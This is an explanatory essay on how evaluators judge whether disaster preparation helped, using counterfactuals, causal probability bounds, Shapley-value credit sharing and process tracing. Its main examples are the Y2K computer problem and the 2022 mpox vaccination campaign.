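# Judging After a Crisis Whether Earlier Risk Preparation Helped

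## What is being judged, and why it is hard

Governments, companies and charities spend money preparing for disasters such as floods, epidemics and computer failures. After a disaster, or after the date expected for it passes without one, someone has to judge whether the preparation made a difference. This is a task for evaluation, the branch of applied research that assesses what policies and programmes achieve. Its standard methods work best on things that happen often and to many people, and most disasters do neither.

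The Year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem is a well-known example. From the 1960s programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, and many people feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read "00" as 1900 and fail. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) estimates that organisations in the United States alone spent about $100 billion on the problem. The power stayed on at midnight, and within twelve hours American officials were taking questions about whether the warnings had been overblown, according to UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000). John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, said that without the work, systems in telecommunications and finance "would simply have not functioned". Paddy Tipping, the British minister responsible, remembered the night as "a job well done"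 in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*.

The sceptics felt just as vindicated, and cited the same uneventful night as evidence. The journalist Christopher Dorobek reported in *Feds now find themselves defending success on Y2K* (2000) that within days critics were pointing to countries that had supposedly prepared less and had come through anyway. The Australian economist John Quiggin later wrote in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that events had borne the sceptics out and that most of the money had been wasted.

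### Preparation and the counterfactual

Preparation is work done before a hazard strikes, to prevent it or to limit its damage. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) has a separate term for each aim. UNDRR's *Prevention* defines prevention as avoiding disaster risks altogether, for example with embankments, earthquake-resistant buildings or immunisation. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017) defines preparedness as the capacity to anticipate, respond to and recover from a disaster, which people build up through contingency plans, stockpiles, training and exercises. The Y2K programmes included both prevention (rewriting the date code) and preparedness (keeping extra technicians on duty over New Year). Either could explain why little went wrong that night, so a claim that "the preparation worked" needs to specify which part worked.

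Judging whether preparation helped requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the preparation if everything else had been the same. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance on evaluating government programmes, gives this idea a central place. If a flood does £2 million of damage in a town with a barrier, and would have done £5 million without one, the barrier's effect is £3 million. People can count the £2 million after the flood, but the £5 million is always an estimate, and most arguments about preparation are about this kind of estimate.

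A common mistake is to assume that the worst case would have happened without preparation. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who teaches crisis management, told an audience at Harvard Kennedy School (2025) that she measures success by the gap between how badly things could have gone and what happened. This sensibly corrects the habit of calling every disaster a failure of the people who prepared for it. But many outcomes that could have happened would not have, even without preparation, so a programme measured against the most pessimistic forecast gets credit for preventing harm that was never going to occur.

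The judgement also depends on how people would have reacted without the preparation, and it is easy to imagine that nobody would have. Quiggin quotes Koskinen as saying that "the world as we knew it would end" if people had done nothing beyond what they had already done by about 1998. Quiggin compares the programme instead with what he calls "fix on failure", which means leaving most systems alone and repairing the ones that break. An interviewer for the US government's Office of International Information Programs (2000) asked Koskinen about much the same alternative that January. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, told the BBC that without preparation "lots of stuff would have broken", but that most of the damage would have been minor and easy to repair.

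Quiggin's method seems right on this point, even if one disputes the conclusion. A company whose payroll program fails will call someone to fix it, so the counterfactual should include the repair and count the harm that occurs before it is finished. A payroll may be a few days late, but an aircraft whose navigation system fails could crash, so Quiggin excluded from "fix on failure" the few critical systems that have to run without a break.

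### Effect, value and the quality of the decision

People who ask whether preparation "was worth it" may be asking any of three things:

- Did the work reduce harm?
- Was the reduction worth what it cost?
- Was the decision to do the work sound, given what people knew when they made it?

An invented case shows how these differ. A town council can buy a flood barrier for £4 million that will last ten years. Its engineers report a 10% chance each year of a flood that would do £10 million of damage, all of which the barrier would prevent. Over ten years, that is one expected flood and £10 million of expected damage, so the council buys the barrier. Only one small flood comes in that time, and the barrier prevents the £1 million of damage it would have done. The barrier reduced harm, but it was not worth the cost, because the town paid £4 million to save £1 million. The decision was still sound,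 because on the figures the council had, it was spending £4 million to prevent an expected £10 million of damage.

Now suppose the engineers had put the yearly chance at 1%. Expected damage over the decade falls to £1 million, and £4 million is a poor price for avoiding it. If the £10 million flood then turns up anyway, the barrier has paid for itself two and a half times over, and the council will probably receive praise for a decision that was unsound when it was made. (A town that such a loss would ruin might reasonably pay more than the expected damage, as people do when they buy insurance. The example leaves this out.)

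HM Treasury assigns the questions of harm and cost to different kinds of study. An impact evaluation estimates what difference a programme made. A value-for-money evaluation then sets the benefits against the costs, ideally comparing the programme with doing nothing and with other ways of reaching the same goal. Side benefits also count. Officials defending the Y2K budgets told Dorobek that they now had complete inventories of their systems and had finally got rid of outdated ones. Those gains would be real even if the date bug had been harmless. Judging the decision is a separate task, in which the evaluator has to set aside what happened later. This is hard because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was (hindsight bias).

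Much of the Y2K dispute consists of people answering different questions. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called the effort justified because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced its members that the threat was real. That reasoning defends the decision to prepare, and it could hold even if the repairs prevented very little. Critics who replied that the money had been wasted were talking about value. Quiggin is unusual in addressing the effect of the work, its value and the decision itself. He grants that the work prevented some minor problems, holds that most of the spending was wasted, and argues that the evidence available early in 1999 should already have led governments to a cheaper strategy. He and the committee contradict each other most directly on that last point, which depends on what people knew in 1999 and has little to do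 with how quiet January 2000 was.

### The preparedness paradox and the tiger repellent

The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation prevents the visible harm that would have shown it was needed. In NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), Kayyem described this as a trap for her profession, because the more people prepare, the less destruction there is, and then everyone wonders why they bothered. Three years later, at Harvard Kennedy School, she said that an agency that gets better at handling disasters finds its budget harder to defend, because it cannot demonstrate the benefit until something bad happens, and then the public tends to think it failed.

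Her best example of the paradox was Y2K. She told NPR that nothing happened because the preparation worked, but whether it worked is the point in dispute. The paradox describes a mistake people make about preparation that worked, so we need separate evidence that it worked before accusing anyone of that mistake. Otherwise the same argument could be used to defend any programme, including a useless one.

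Anthony Finkelstein, a professor of software systems engineering at University College London, had that opposite error in mind when he compared the Y2K programme's defenders to a man selling tiger repellent in Golders Green, a London suburb. The salesman tells his customers, "No-one who bought my tiger repellent has been hurt." Finkelstein complained to the BBC that nobody had measured how often computer systems fail in an ordinary week. Without that baseline, neither side could use the glitches of January 2000 as evidence.

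As a writer for Slate pointed out, the absence of trouble was just as compatible with success as with a false alarm. A small calculation illustrates the point. Suppose an observer begins by thinking two stories equally likely: the danger was serious and the repairs dealt with it, or the danger was trivial all along. Say the chance of a quiet night is 90% on the first story and 99% on the second. After the quiet night, the observer's odds move from 50:50 to about 48:52, so someone who believed either story in December had little reason to change their mind in January. The quiet night does count heavily against a third story, that the danger was serious and the repairs were useless, but hardly anyone was defending that one.

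The preparedness paradox leads people to cut programmes that work, while the tiger-repellent error leads them to keep funding programmes that do nothing. Quiggin thinks incentives inside organisations favoured the second error in preparing for Y2K. A manager who recommended full repairs could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while one who recommended waiting would gain little if right and be blamed for any failure.

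### Four obstacles

To get past this stalemate, an evaluator needs evidence that is more likely under one rival explanation than under another. Such evidence is scarce for several reasons.

Crises are rare, so luck can't be averaged out as it is over thousands of patients in a drug trial. Y2K, for example, happened once. Even hurricanes provide few cases. Kayyem counted seven in the United States that did more than $1 billion of damage between 2017 and 2020, and only six in the whole of the 1980s. She also compares two Japanese nuclear plants struck by the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Fukushima melted down but Onagawa did not, and she credits the people at Onagawa, who had built and trained for a safe failure. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre, which helps her case, but a comparison of two plants can't show how much of the difference came from emergency training and how much from the site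 or the construction.

The usual way to estimate a counterfactual is to find a comparison group of people, places or organisations without the preparation, but these also differ from the prepared group in other ways. Kayyem told NPR that in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, people in long-settled coastal villages survived at a higher rate than newer settlers and tourists, because they knew to run when the sea drew back. That knowledge may well explain the difference, but people whose families had lived there for generations presumably also knew the quickest paths uphill, which would have helped them anyway. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor affects both preparation and outcome and so distorts the comparison. Confounding can make preparation look more effective than it was, as when a rich country has both better emergency plans and better hospitals. It can also hide a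 real benefit. Towns on the most dangerous rivers tend to build the highest embankments, and they may still flood more often than towns that never needed any.

Preparation can also affect people who did not prepare, which is called a spillover. Immunised people protect their unimmunised neighbours by not infecting them, so comparing the two groups makes the vaccine look weaker than it is. HM Treasury calls this "contamination" and advises evaluators to minimise it. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem attributed the success of countries that started late on Y2K to spillover, saying they learned from the early starters and made their repairs faster. Quiggin doubted this, because the official account had stressed the slow checking of huge numbers of individual devices, and asked why Australia had not waited and learned from others too. Spillovers can also do harm.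 An embankment on one side of a river may push water onto the other side, in which case comparing the two sides makes the embankment look better than it is.

Finally, the judges often have a stake. The Senate committee was judging an effort it had urged on for almost two years. Quiggin notes that after a national outlay of about A$12 billion, Australia's official accounting was a 17-page report and a press release, which made no attempt to weigh benefits against costs. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT News, the people asked in January 2000 whether the Y2K work had been wasted included members of the Y2K team, and most of those present saw some benefit. Sceptics have reputations to protect too. Quiggin had published an article in September 1999 predicting that the bug might never cause trouble.

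Interests also affect which facts come to light. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, thought that people who had suffered failures were "simply embarrassed" (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). HM Treasury recommends hiring independent evaluators as one way to make findings credible. This helps with biased judges but does much less to address failures that nobody recorded.

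### The main kinds of evidence

Evaluators have four main ways to estimate what would have happened without the preparation. The most familiar is to compare prepared groups with unprepared ones, or a place with itself at an earlier date. This comparison is most convincing when preparation is assigned at random, because randomization evens out both known and unknown confounding factors. Disaster programmes seldom allow random assignment.

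Tracing examines a single case. The evaluator checks each link between the preparation and the outcome against documents and events, looking for evidence we would expect under only one explanation. This can establish that a stockpile reached the hospitals that needed it, but not precisely how many lives it saved.

To calculate avoided loss, analysts estimate the damage that would have occurred without the preparation and subtract the damage that did occur. The estimate usually comes from a model, and the accuracy of the result depends on the assumptions behind it.

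Tests can produce evidence before a crisis. An engineer can set the clock forward on two copies of a program, one repaired and one not, and compare what happens. This is about as close as anyone can get to observing the counterfactual directly, though only for that program under those conditions. Exercises and false alarms are less exact tests. Some years after the 2004 tsunami, another large undersea earthquake set off the new alarms and people ran to higher ground, but no tsunami followed. Kayyem counts this as a success, and it did show that the warning reached people and that they acted on it. We can still only estimate how many of them would have outrun a real wave.

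## Stating the claim and working out how much credit it can earn

The claim "our work helped" is too vague to check. Before looking for evidence, an evaluator has to write out how the preparation could have reduced the harm and what would have happened without the work.

### From the work to a smaller loss

Preparation helped only if it produced a capability, people used that capability in the crisis, and using it reduced the loss. If any of these conditions is not met, the claim fails. A stockpile of masks that rotted in the warehouse fails the first condition, and a backup radio network that nobody switched on fails the second. If a whole town evacuates from a fire that never arrives, the plan fails the third, because people used it but it saved no lives.

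The 2022 mpox outbreak is a real chain to check. Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, spread that summer through Europe and the Americas, mostly among men who have sex with men. A vaccine was ready in time. *Public Health Impact of the MVA-BN Vaccine During the 2022 Mpox Outbreak* (Katsandres, Scheele and colleagues, 2025), a review one of whose authors works for the vaccine's maker, Bavarian Nordic, reports that the United States approved the company's smallpox vaccine for use against both diseases in 2019.

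People also used the vaccine, though many got it late. Los Angeles County began distributing it in July, but across the United States first doses peaked in the week of 7 August, just after daily reported cases peaked. Protection takes about two weeks to develop, so many doses came too late to explain why the outbreak began to shrink.

The hardest link to establish is that the vaccine reduced cases, because men were also cutting down on sexual partners. According to *Dynamics of global mpox epidemics, 1970–2025*, most researchers who modelled the outbreak from real data concluded that this change was a key reason it eased.

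### Choosing the alternative

Liang, Suen and colleagues (2024), in *A Microsimulation Model of Mpox in Los Angeles County*, tried to separate these influences. They simulated about 263,000 men week by week for 40 weeks and adjusted the model until its first 12 weeks matched the county's records. Then they reran it with different vaccination campaigns. Several of the researchers work for the health department that ran the real campaign. The table shows how many more cases they estimated under each alternative. The last row follows from the definition of a counterfactual, not from their model.

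| What would have happened instead | Extra cases | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccination | 656 | 548–777 |
| Same campaign, 8 weeks later | 472 | 391–546 |
| Same campaign, 4 weeks later | 292 | 231–350 |
| Same campaign, 2 weeks later | 235 | 166–298 |
| Half the vaccination rate | 194 | 96–294 |
| Someone else gives the same doses on time | 0 | – |

So the health department prevented between zero and 656 cases, depending on what would have replaced its campaign. "No vaccination" is the right comparison for judging whether vaccination works. To judge what the department added, an evaluator needs to compare its campaign with the most likely replacement, or weight several by their probability if unsure. If there was a 20% chance of no vaccination, a 50% chance of an eight-week delay and a 30% chance that someone else would have stepped in on time, the department's expected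 contribution is about 367 cases prevented. Someone claiming credit for the research behind the vaccine would instead have to ask whether another suitable vaccine would have existed by 2022.

Every simulated alternative keeps the men's sexual behaviour as it actually was. This matters because, in the same model, cases would have been 95% higher if men had cut down on partners three weeks later, and 28% higher with no vaccine. If men would have been even slightly more cautious without a vaccine, the vaccine prevented fewer cases than the table suggests.

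A testable claim might now read: "Because regulators had approved the vaccine before 2022, Los Angeles County could start vaccinating in July 2022, and it had fewer mpox cases by April 2023 than it would have had if it had started eight weeks later." This specifies the preparatory work, how it was used, the measure of harm, the period and the alternative, and an evaluator could find any part of it false.

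### The probability of necessity

Sometimes the question is about one party out of many. For example, a hospital prepares for a storm and stays open, and its board wants to know whether it would have stayed open without the preparation. The probability of necessity is the chance that, without the preparation, it would have closed.

Let p₁ be the share of prepared hospitals that stay open, and p₀ the share of unprepared ones. If preparation is unrelated to everything else that keeps a hospital open, then the probability of necessity (PN) lies within bounds that Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived:

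$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\right)\ \le\ PN\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

If 90% of prepared hospitals stay open and 60% of unprepared ones do, the lower bound is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.9, or 33%, and the upper bound is (1 − 0.6)/0.9, or 44%.

Collecting data on more hospitals won't close that gap. Suppose 100 hospitals prepared and 90 stayed open. Judging by the unprepared hospitals, 60 of the 100 would have stayed open without preparing. The simplest explanation is that preparation saved 30 and harmed none. But preparation can backfire, as when a hospital moves its generator to a basement that then floods. If preparation caused all 10 closures, then only 50 of the 90 survivors would have stayed open anyway, and preparation saved the other 40. Both explanations fit the figures, and we can't observe the same hospital in the same storm both with and without preparation. We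 can therefore say only that preparation saved between 30 and 40 of the 90.

If the evaluator can rule out backfiring, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the answer is 33%. Knowing part of how the causes fit together can also narrow the range, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains.

The 33% figure is low, even though the programme cut closures from 40 in 100 hospitals to 10, because most hospitals would have stayed open without it. Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which here is the chance that an unprepared hospital that closed would have stayed open if it had prepared. On the same figures, that is between 75% and 100%. Both measures are correct, so a programme's supporters could quote the higher one and its critics the lower.

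American courts have often held a defendant responsible for someone's illness only if exposure more than doubled the risk, since (without confounding) the probability of necessity is then above 50%. By that standard, preparation would get credit for keeping a hospital open only if prepared hospitals stayed open more than twice as often as unprepared ones, which is impossible if 60% of unprepared hospitals stay open. If at least half of unprepared parties survive a crisis, group figures alone can't show that a particular survivor probably owed its survival to preparation.

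### When preparation is not random

The bounds above depend on preparation being unrelated to other causes of survival. If richer hospitals are the ones that prepare, we can no longer use the 60% figure to estimate how the prepared hospitals would have done without preparing. All of the survivors might have survived anyway, or none of them, so from the group figures alone the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 100%.

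Tian and Pearl found that the range narrows again if evaluators combine those figures with a trial that assigns preparation at random. Suppose half of all hospitals choose to prepare and, as before, 90% of them stay open, compared with 60% of the rest. A trial then finds that 70% of all hospitals would stay open without preparation. For the average to be 70%, 80% of the hospitals that chose to prepare would have stayed open without it. Preparation therefore saved between 10 and 20 of every 90 survivors, and the probability of necessity falls to between 11% and 22%.

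If the trial's figure is 50% instead, the hospitals that prepared would have managed only 40% without preparing, perhaps because they were in the most exposed places. The range then rises to 56–67%. An evaluator who saw only the 90% and the 60% could not tell these two situations apart.

A trial alone can also mislead. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In the trial, 16 in every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 die without it, so the drug seems to explain one death in eight among its users. But when patients choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users die and 28 in 1,000 non-users do. The two groups are equal in size, so deaths among non-users come to 14 per 1,000 patients overall. That equals the trial's death rate without the drug, so if nobody took it, the non-users would account for all the deaths. Every user who died would therefore have lived without the drug. Tian and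 Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point, but a trial of preparation could mislead in the same way, because the parties that choose to prepare may respond to it differently from the average party in a trial.

When a trial isn't possible, evaluators can sometimes use a study that adjusts for confounding factors, but this works only if they have measured the right ones.

### Sharing credit between safeguards

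Suppose a hospital loses mains power, and its generator and battery bank prevent £6 million of harm, though either alone would have been enough. On a simple counterfactual test, the generator gets no credit, because the battery bank would have prevented the same harm without it. The battery bank gets no credit for the same reason, even though together they prevented all of the harm.

Now suppose the hospital has a generator and a fuel store, and each is useless without the other. If either had been missing, the hospital would have suffered the whole £6 million loss. Each supplier can therefore claim to have prevented £6 million of harm. Both calculations are correct, but each assumes the other supplier's contribution was in place, so adding them to get £12 million counts the same £6 million twice.

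This happens whenever several contributors are necessary. *The causal pie model* uses an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a lamp needs a bulb, wiring, a switch, a grid and a power source. Each is fully responsible for the light, so the system contains "500% causality". When epidemiologists use real data to estimate the share of a disease due to each of several exposures, the shares can also add up to more than 100%, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes.

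The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, always divides the total exactly. Imagine the safeguards joining one at a time, note how much each adds when it joins, and average this over every possible order. With two safeguards there are only two orders:

| For each safeguard | Either was enough | Both were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Added when it joins first | £6m | £0 |
| Added when it joins second | £0 | £6m |
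| Shapley value (the average) | £3m | £3m |
| Lost if it alone were missing | £0 | £6m |
| Sum of both safeguards' separate claims | £0 | £12m |

In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez apply the method to lawsuits in which several people's wrongdoing led to one harm. It seems a reasonable way to share out praise or blame, but a manager deciding what to cut needs to know which column applies, and the Shapley value is £3 million in both. If either safeguard was enough, the hospital could have done without one of them in this power cut, whereas if both were needed, removing one makes the other worthless. An evaluation should therefore report the loss from removing each safeguard as well as its Shapley value.

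Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people should also use the method to decide what to fund. In one of his examples, two donors have $1,000 each. They can pool their money for a project worth 15 units of good, or each pay for a separate project worth 10. A donor who claims all 15 units will prefer to pool, although separate projects would do 20 units of good in total. Each donor's Shapley value from pooling is only 7.5, so donors who use it will choose the separate projects. However, if one donor has already paid into the joint project and can't get the money back, the other would add 15 units by joining, and the Shapley value would wrongly favor a separate project.

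The result also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders lead 500,000 more people to use a government vaccination service. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000, although the charity did the same work.

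Models of the mpox outbreak show how much the order of counting can matter. In Clay and colleagues' model of Washington, DC, as described by Katsandres and colleagues, vaccination alone prevented 79% of cases, changes in behaviour alone prevented 25%, and the two together prevented 84%. The separate figures add up to 104%. Vaccination adds 79 percentage points if it is counted first and 59 if it is counted after the change in behaviour. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 69 points, and behaviour gets the remaining 15. In Zhang and colleagues' model of England, vaccination alone would have prevented 9.8% of infections, but only another 0.1% on top of the other measures. Anyone quoting a figure for what the vaccine achieved should say what else was already in place.

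### Tracing a single case

An evaluator often has one hospital, one crisis and no comparison group. John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's Auditor General, developed contribution analysis for programmes that evaluators can't test by experiment. The Institutional Learning and Change Initiative (ILAC), which worked on agricultural research, published his short guide, *Contribution Analysis*, in 2008.

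The evaluator first states the question and how much confidence the answer needs, then writes out a "theory of change", the causal chain with the assumptions and risks at every link. The evaluator collects the existing evidence, looks for the weakest links, gathers new evidence on those, and revises the account, repeating as needed. Mayne considers it reasonable to conclude that the programme contributed if the theory was plausible, people did the planned work, the expected results followed, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences. Not every link needs new research. If earlier studies have established that a vaccine works, it may be enough to show that people received it.

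Suppose a hospital's computers fail for four days and its wards carry on with paper records. The managers credit a drill they held the year before. Their explanation would be weaker if the staff who attended the drill had left before the failure. A rival explanation is that the older nurses remembered how to work on paper.

Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* uses process tracing to judge the strength of a piece of evidence, which Mayne's guide doesn't explain how to do. Process tracing is a method of historical and political research in which the investigator asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The managers' praise for the drill is weak evidence, because they would probably praise it either way.

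Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes two more useful tests. A hoop test checks for something that must be there if the claim is true. For the drill to have helped, some of the staff on duty must have attended it. If none had, the claim fails. If some had, the claim survives, but the older nurses might still deserve the credit. A smoking-gun test checks for something that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. For example, if the records showed that the wards had numbered patients with a scheme invented by the drill's organisers, that would all but prove that the drill contributed. Not finding the scheme would weaken the claim only slightly, since staff could have learned from the drill and still numbered patients some other way.

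Some invented probabilities show how differently the two tests behave. An evaluator starts out thinking it 50% likely that the drill contributed.

| | Chance of finding the evidence if the drill contributed | Chance if it did not | Belief after finding it | Belief after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test (trained staff on duty) | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking-gun test (drill's numbering scheme) | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

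In principle, a single piece of evidence could confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others. Collier calls this a doubly decisive test, but warns that final elimination is hard to achieve in social science. More than one explanation can also be true. The older nurses may have taught the paper system to colleagues who had learned the numbering scheme at the drill. Befani and Mayne call such a combination a "causal package" and ask whether the programme was an essential part of it.

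Even if the drill's numbering scheme appears in the records, the older nurses might have devised another one within an hour without the drill, in which case it helped very little.

Accident investigators face the same problem when they say that "but for" some failure, a disaster would not have happened. *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety* (Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth, 2022) reports complaints that such claims reduce complicated events to a simple chain and turn investigations into a search for broken rules. It proposes that investigators instead take a risk model of the system, update it with everything known about the accident, change one fact, and calculate how likely the disaster would then have been.

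The updating can change the answer considerably. Suppose a safety valve fails and a pipe bursts. The valve's failure is also a sign of poor maintenance, and a badly maintained pipe might have burst even with a working valve. The valve is therefore less to blame than investigators would conclude if they assumed that a working valve would have saved the pipe. How much less depends on the risk model, and a model that engineers built and checked before the accident will be more convincing than one built afterwards.

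## When the disaster does not come: the Year 2000 computer problem

The lack of major computer failures on 1 January 2000 could not show whether the repairs had been needed. Other evidence can help, including engineers' earlier tests of unrepaired systems, what happened at organisations that never made the repairs, and the faults that occurred despite the repair work.

### The fault and the bill

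A program that stores years as two digits makes errors when it compares dates on either side of 2000. In January 2000, the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera read the year as 1900, treated a child born in 1995 as a 95-year-old and denied the parents a family subsidy. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists dozens of such cases. Martyn Thomas ran international Y2K services at the consulting firm Deloitte for several years, so he knew the work well and had a stake in its reputation.

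A system with the Year 2000 problem fails when it first handles a date in 2000, which can happen years before 2000 arrives. About 10% of Visa's card terminals could not read cards that expired after 1999, and for a time Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards. Programmers could rewrite every year with four digits, or keep two digits and have the program interpret 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019. The second repair was cheaper but only postponed the problem.

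Nobody knows what all this cost. Thomas gives a worldwide figure of $300 billion to $500 billion but says it "is not well evidenced". The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem traced a $500 billion estimate to a Newsweek journalist and also cited $320 billion from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. Koskinen preferred $200 billion. He explained in an interview reprinted in the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000) that he had taken the Commerce Department's estimate of $100 billion for the United States and assumed it was close to half the world's spending.

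Even an accurate total would overstate the cost of the repairs. Many companies replaced old systems that they would have replaced within two or three years anyway, so some of the spending was on purchases they made early.

### The case that most of it was wasted

Quiggin points to three groups that did little and suffered no great harm. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians confined their repairs to critical systems. Quiggin writes that Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. In the United States, officials had worried about 23 million small businesses, but few of them reported failures. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion explained that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. Quiggin replied that this was "fix on failure" working as it should.

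He also had reasons to expect a mild outcome. Computers often fail, so organisations have routines for coping. Where failure would be dangerous, engineers design systems to fail safely. For example, level crossing gates close when the power goes off. Embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment such as lifts and pumps, can lose the date when someone changes a battery, so a machine that depended on the right date would already have stopped. Leap years had presumably been causing program errors since the 1960s without anyone hearing of a disaster.

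One industrial accident weakens the last two arguments. Thomas relays a 1999 account of an aluminium plant whose controllers calculated the date by subtracting the days already counted from 366. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, the answer was zero, which the program could not accept. The whole control system shut down, damaging equipment and halting production for a long time. So some controllers did depend on dates, and a lack of publicity was poor evidence that leap years had done no harm. However, operators at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the shutdown in time to switch to manual control. They avoided millions of dollars in losses without repairing anything beforehand, which gives Quiggin's argument some support.

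### What a quiet 1999 could prove

Quiggin's boldest claim is that the evidence for fixing on failure was "clearly decisive by mid-1999". He relies on a forecast by Gartner, a consultancy that sold Y2K advice, that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of that year. No one had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999. Quiggin therefore put the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 at zero, even without further repairs.

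Zero may be the best single guess, but we also need to know how many failures a quiet year leaves possible. Suppose critical failures happen independently of one another, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If we expect *m* failures in a period, the chance of seeing none is *e*⁻ᵐ. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3, so at the 5% level a quiet 1999 can't rule out an expected three failures in that year. By Gartner's proportions, the number still to come would be:

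$$3.0\times\frac{65}{35}\approx 5.6$$

Five or six later failures might be tolerable if they were in payroll systems, but very bad if one was at a large bank. The calculation does count against forecasts of hundreds of critical failures, and Quiggin deserves credit for noticing that 1999 was a test. But a decision made in June could have used only half of that year's evidence, which is too weak to call "clearly decisive". If the 1999 failures were spread evenly over the year, 17.5% of the total were due by the end of June, and the same calculation allows about 14 later ones.

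Repairs weaken the inference further. According to Thomas, most companies had set themselves a deadline of December 1998, and a sensible manager would have started with the systems due to fail first. 1999 was therefore quiet partly because people had already repaired systems that would have failed that year. If repairs had removed 80% of the critical failures due in 1999, there could have been 15 critical failures that year without repairs, and another 28 afterwards. The systems still unrepaired in 1999 would mostly have been those not due to fail until 2000, and Quiggin's advice would have left them unrepaired.

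The Poisson model also assumes that failures are independent, but a fault in one popular product affects all its users at once. In the last days of December 1999, card terminals that the bank HSBC supplied to British shops began rejecting cards because they checked dates four working days ahead, which fell in 2000. Retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales. When failures cluster like this, a period without any is weaker evidence that none are coming.

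### Turning the clocks forward

Engineers could find date failures early by setting a system's clock forward. In mid-1997 Chrysler set the clocks at its Sterling Heights assembly plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, so nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks used to calculate wages stopped. A year later, a Swedish nuclear utility changed the date on a reactor's computers, expecting nothing to happen. The computers could not recognise the new date and shut the reactor down. Thomas reports both stories second-hand, the Swedish one from a website that collected Y2K incidents.

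If the accounts are accurate, these faults were real and would have occurred on the night if nobody had found them first, but they might not have done much harm. A reactor that shuts itself down is in its safe state, so only electricity would have been lost, and Chrysler could presumably have forced a gate open. Some failures may also have been artefacts of the tests. A security pass that expires in 1998 won't open a door whose clock is set to 1999, but its owner would have renewed it by the time 1999 arrived.

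People also repeat striking results and forget dull ones, so it helps to know the total number of systems tested. The food company Kraft tested 832 programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run production lines. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those had a fault, which comes to about three controllers. Kraft classed every controller as critical, because if a line can't confirm that its food is properly cooked, the company has to stop the line and throw the food away. Whether finding three faults justified testing 832 controllers depends on what the stoppages would have cost.

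Across the economy, embedded chips were much safer than feared. In late 1998 and early 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem heard projections that 2–3% of them would fail. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Heathrow Airport had told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. Koskinen said that after about a year of testing, engineers found that lifts did not have the problem.

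Administrative software was far more vulnerable. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its computer systems would have stopped, including those that paid wages and benefits, according to Koskinen's interview in the National Communications System newsletter. UK ministers reported in *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) that 35% of the vulnerable systems checked at the Ministry of Defence needed fixing and 18% needed major work. These figures come from people defending their own programmes and may be too high. But the gap between them and 0.001% is too wide for exaggeration to explain. It exists because payroll and benefit systems calculate with dates all the time, while most chips never do.

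### Systems that nobody repaired

Organisations that ran out of time or money come closest to showing what would have happened without preparation. The *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) describes several. It comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a small body set up under the United Nations, with World Bank money, to help countries share information. The Ekibastuz-2 power station in Kazakhstan could not afford to replace its computers, and its staff had been running the plant by hand since 1 January. An aluminium plant in Venezuela had left a temperature monitor unrepaired. The monitor failed, and the plant continued in manual mode. Rwanda's customs service lost its computers and went back to paper.

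These cases are evidence that the bug was real, because unrepaired systems failed for the predicted reason. They also support Quiggin, because people coped with the failures. How well people could have coped elsewhere by working manually depends on the job. Each unit at Ekibastuz had 250 devices to control, and the Center noted that controlling them by hand caused "certain difficulties". A large bank could not keep millions of accounts by hand.

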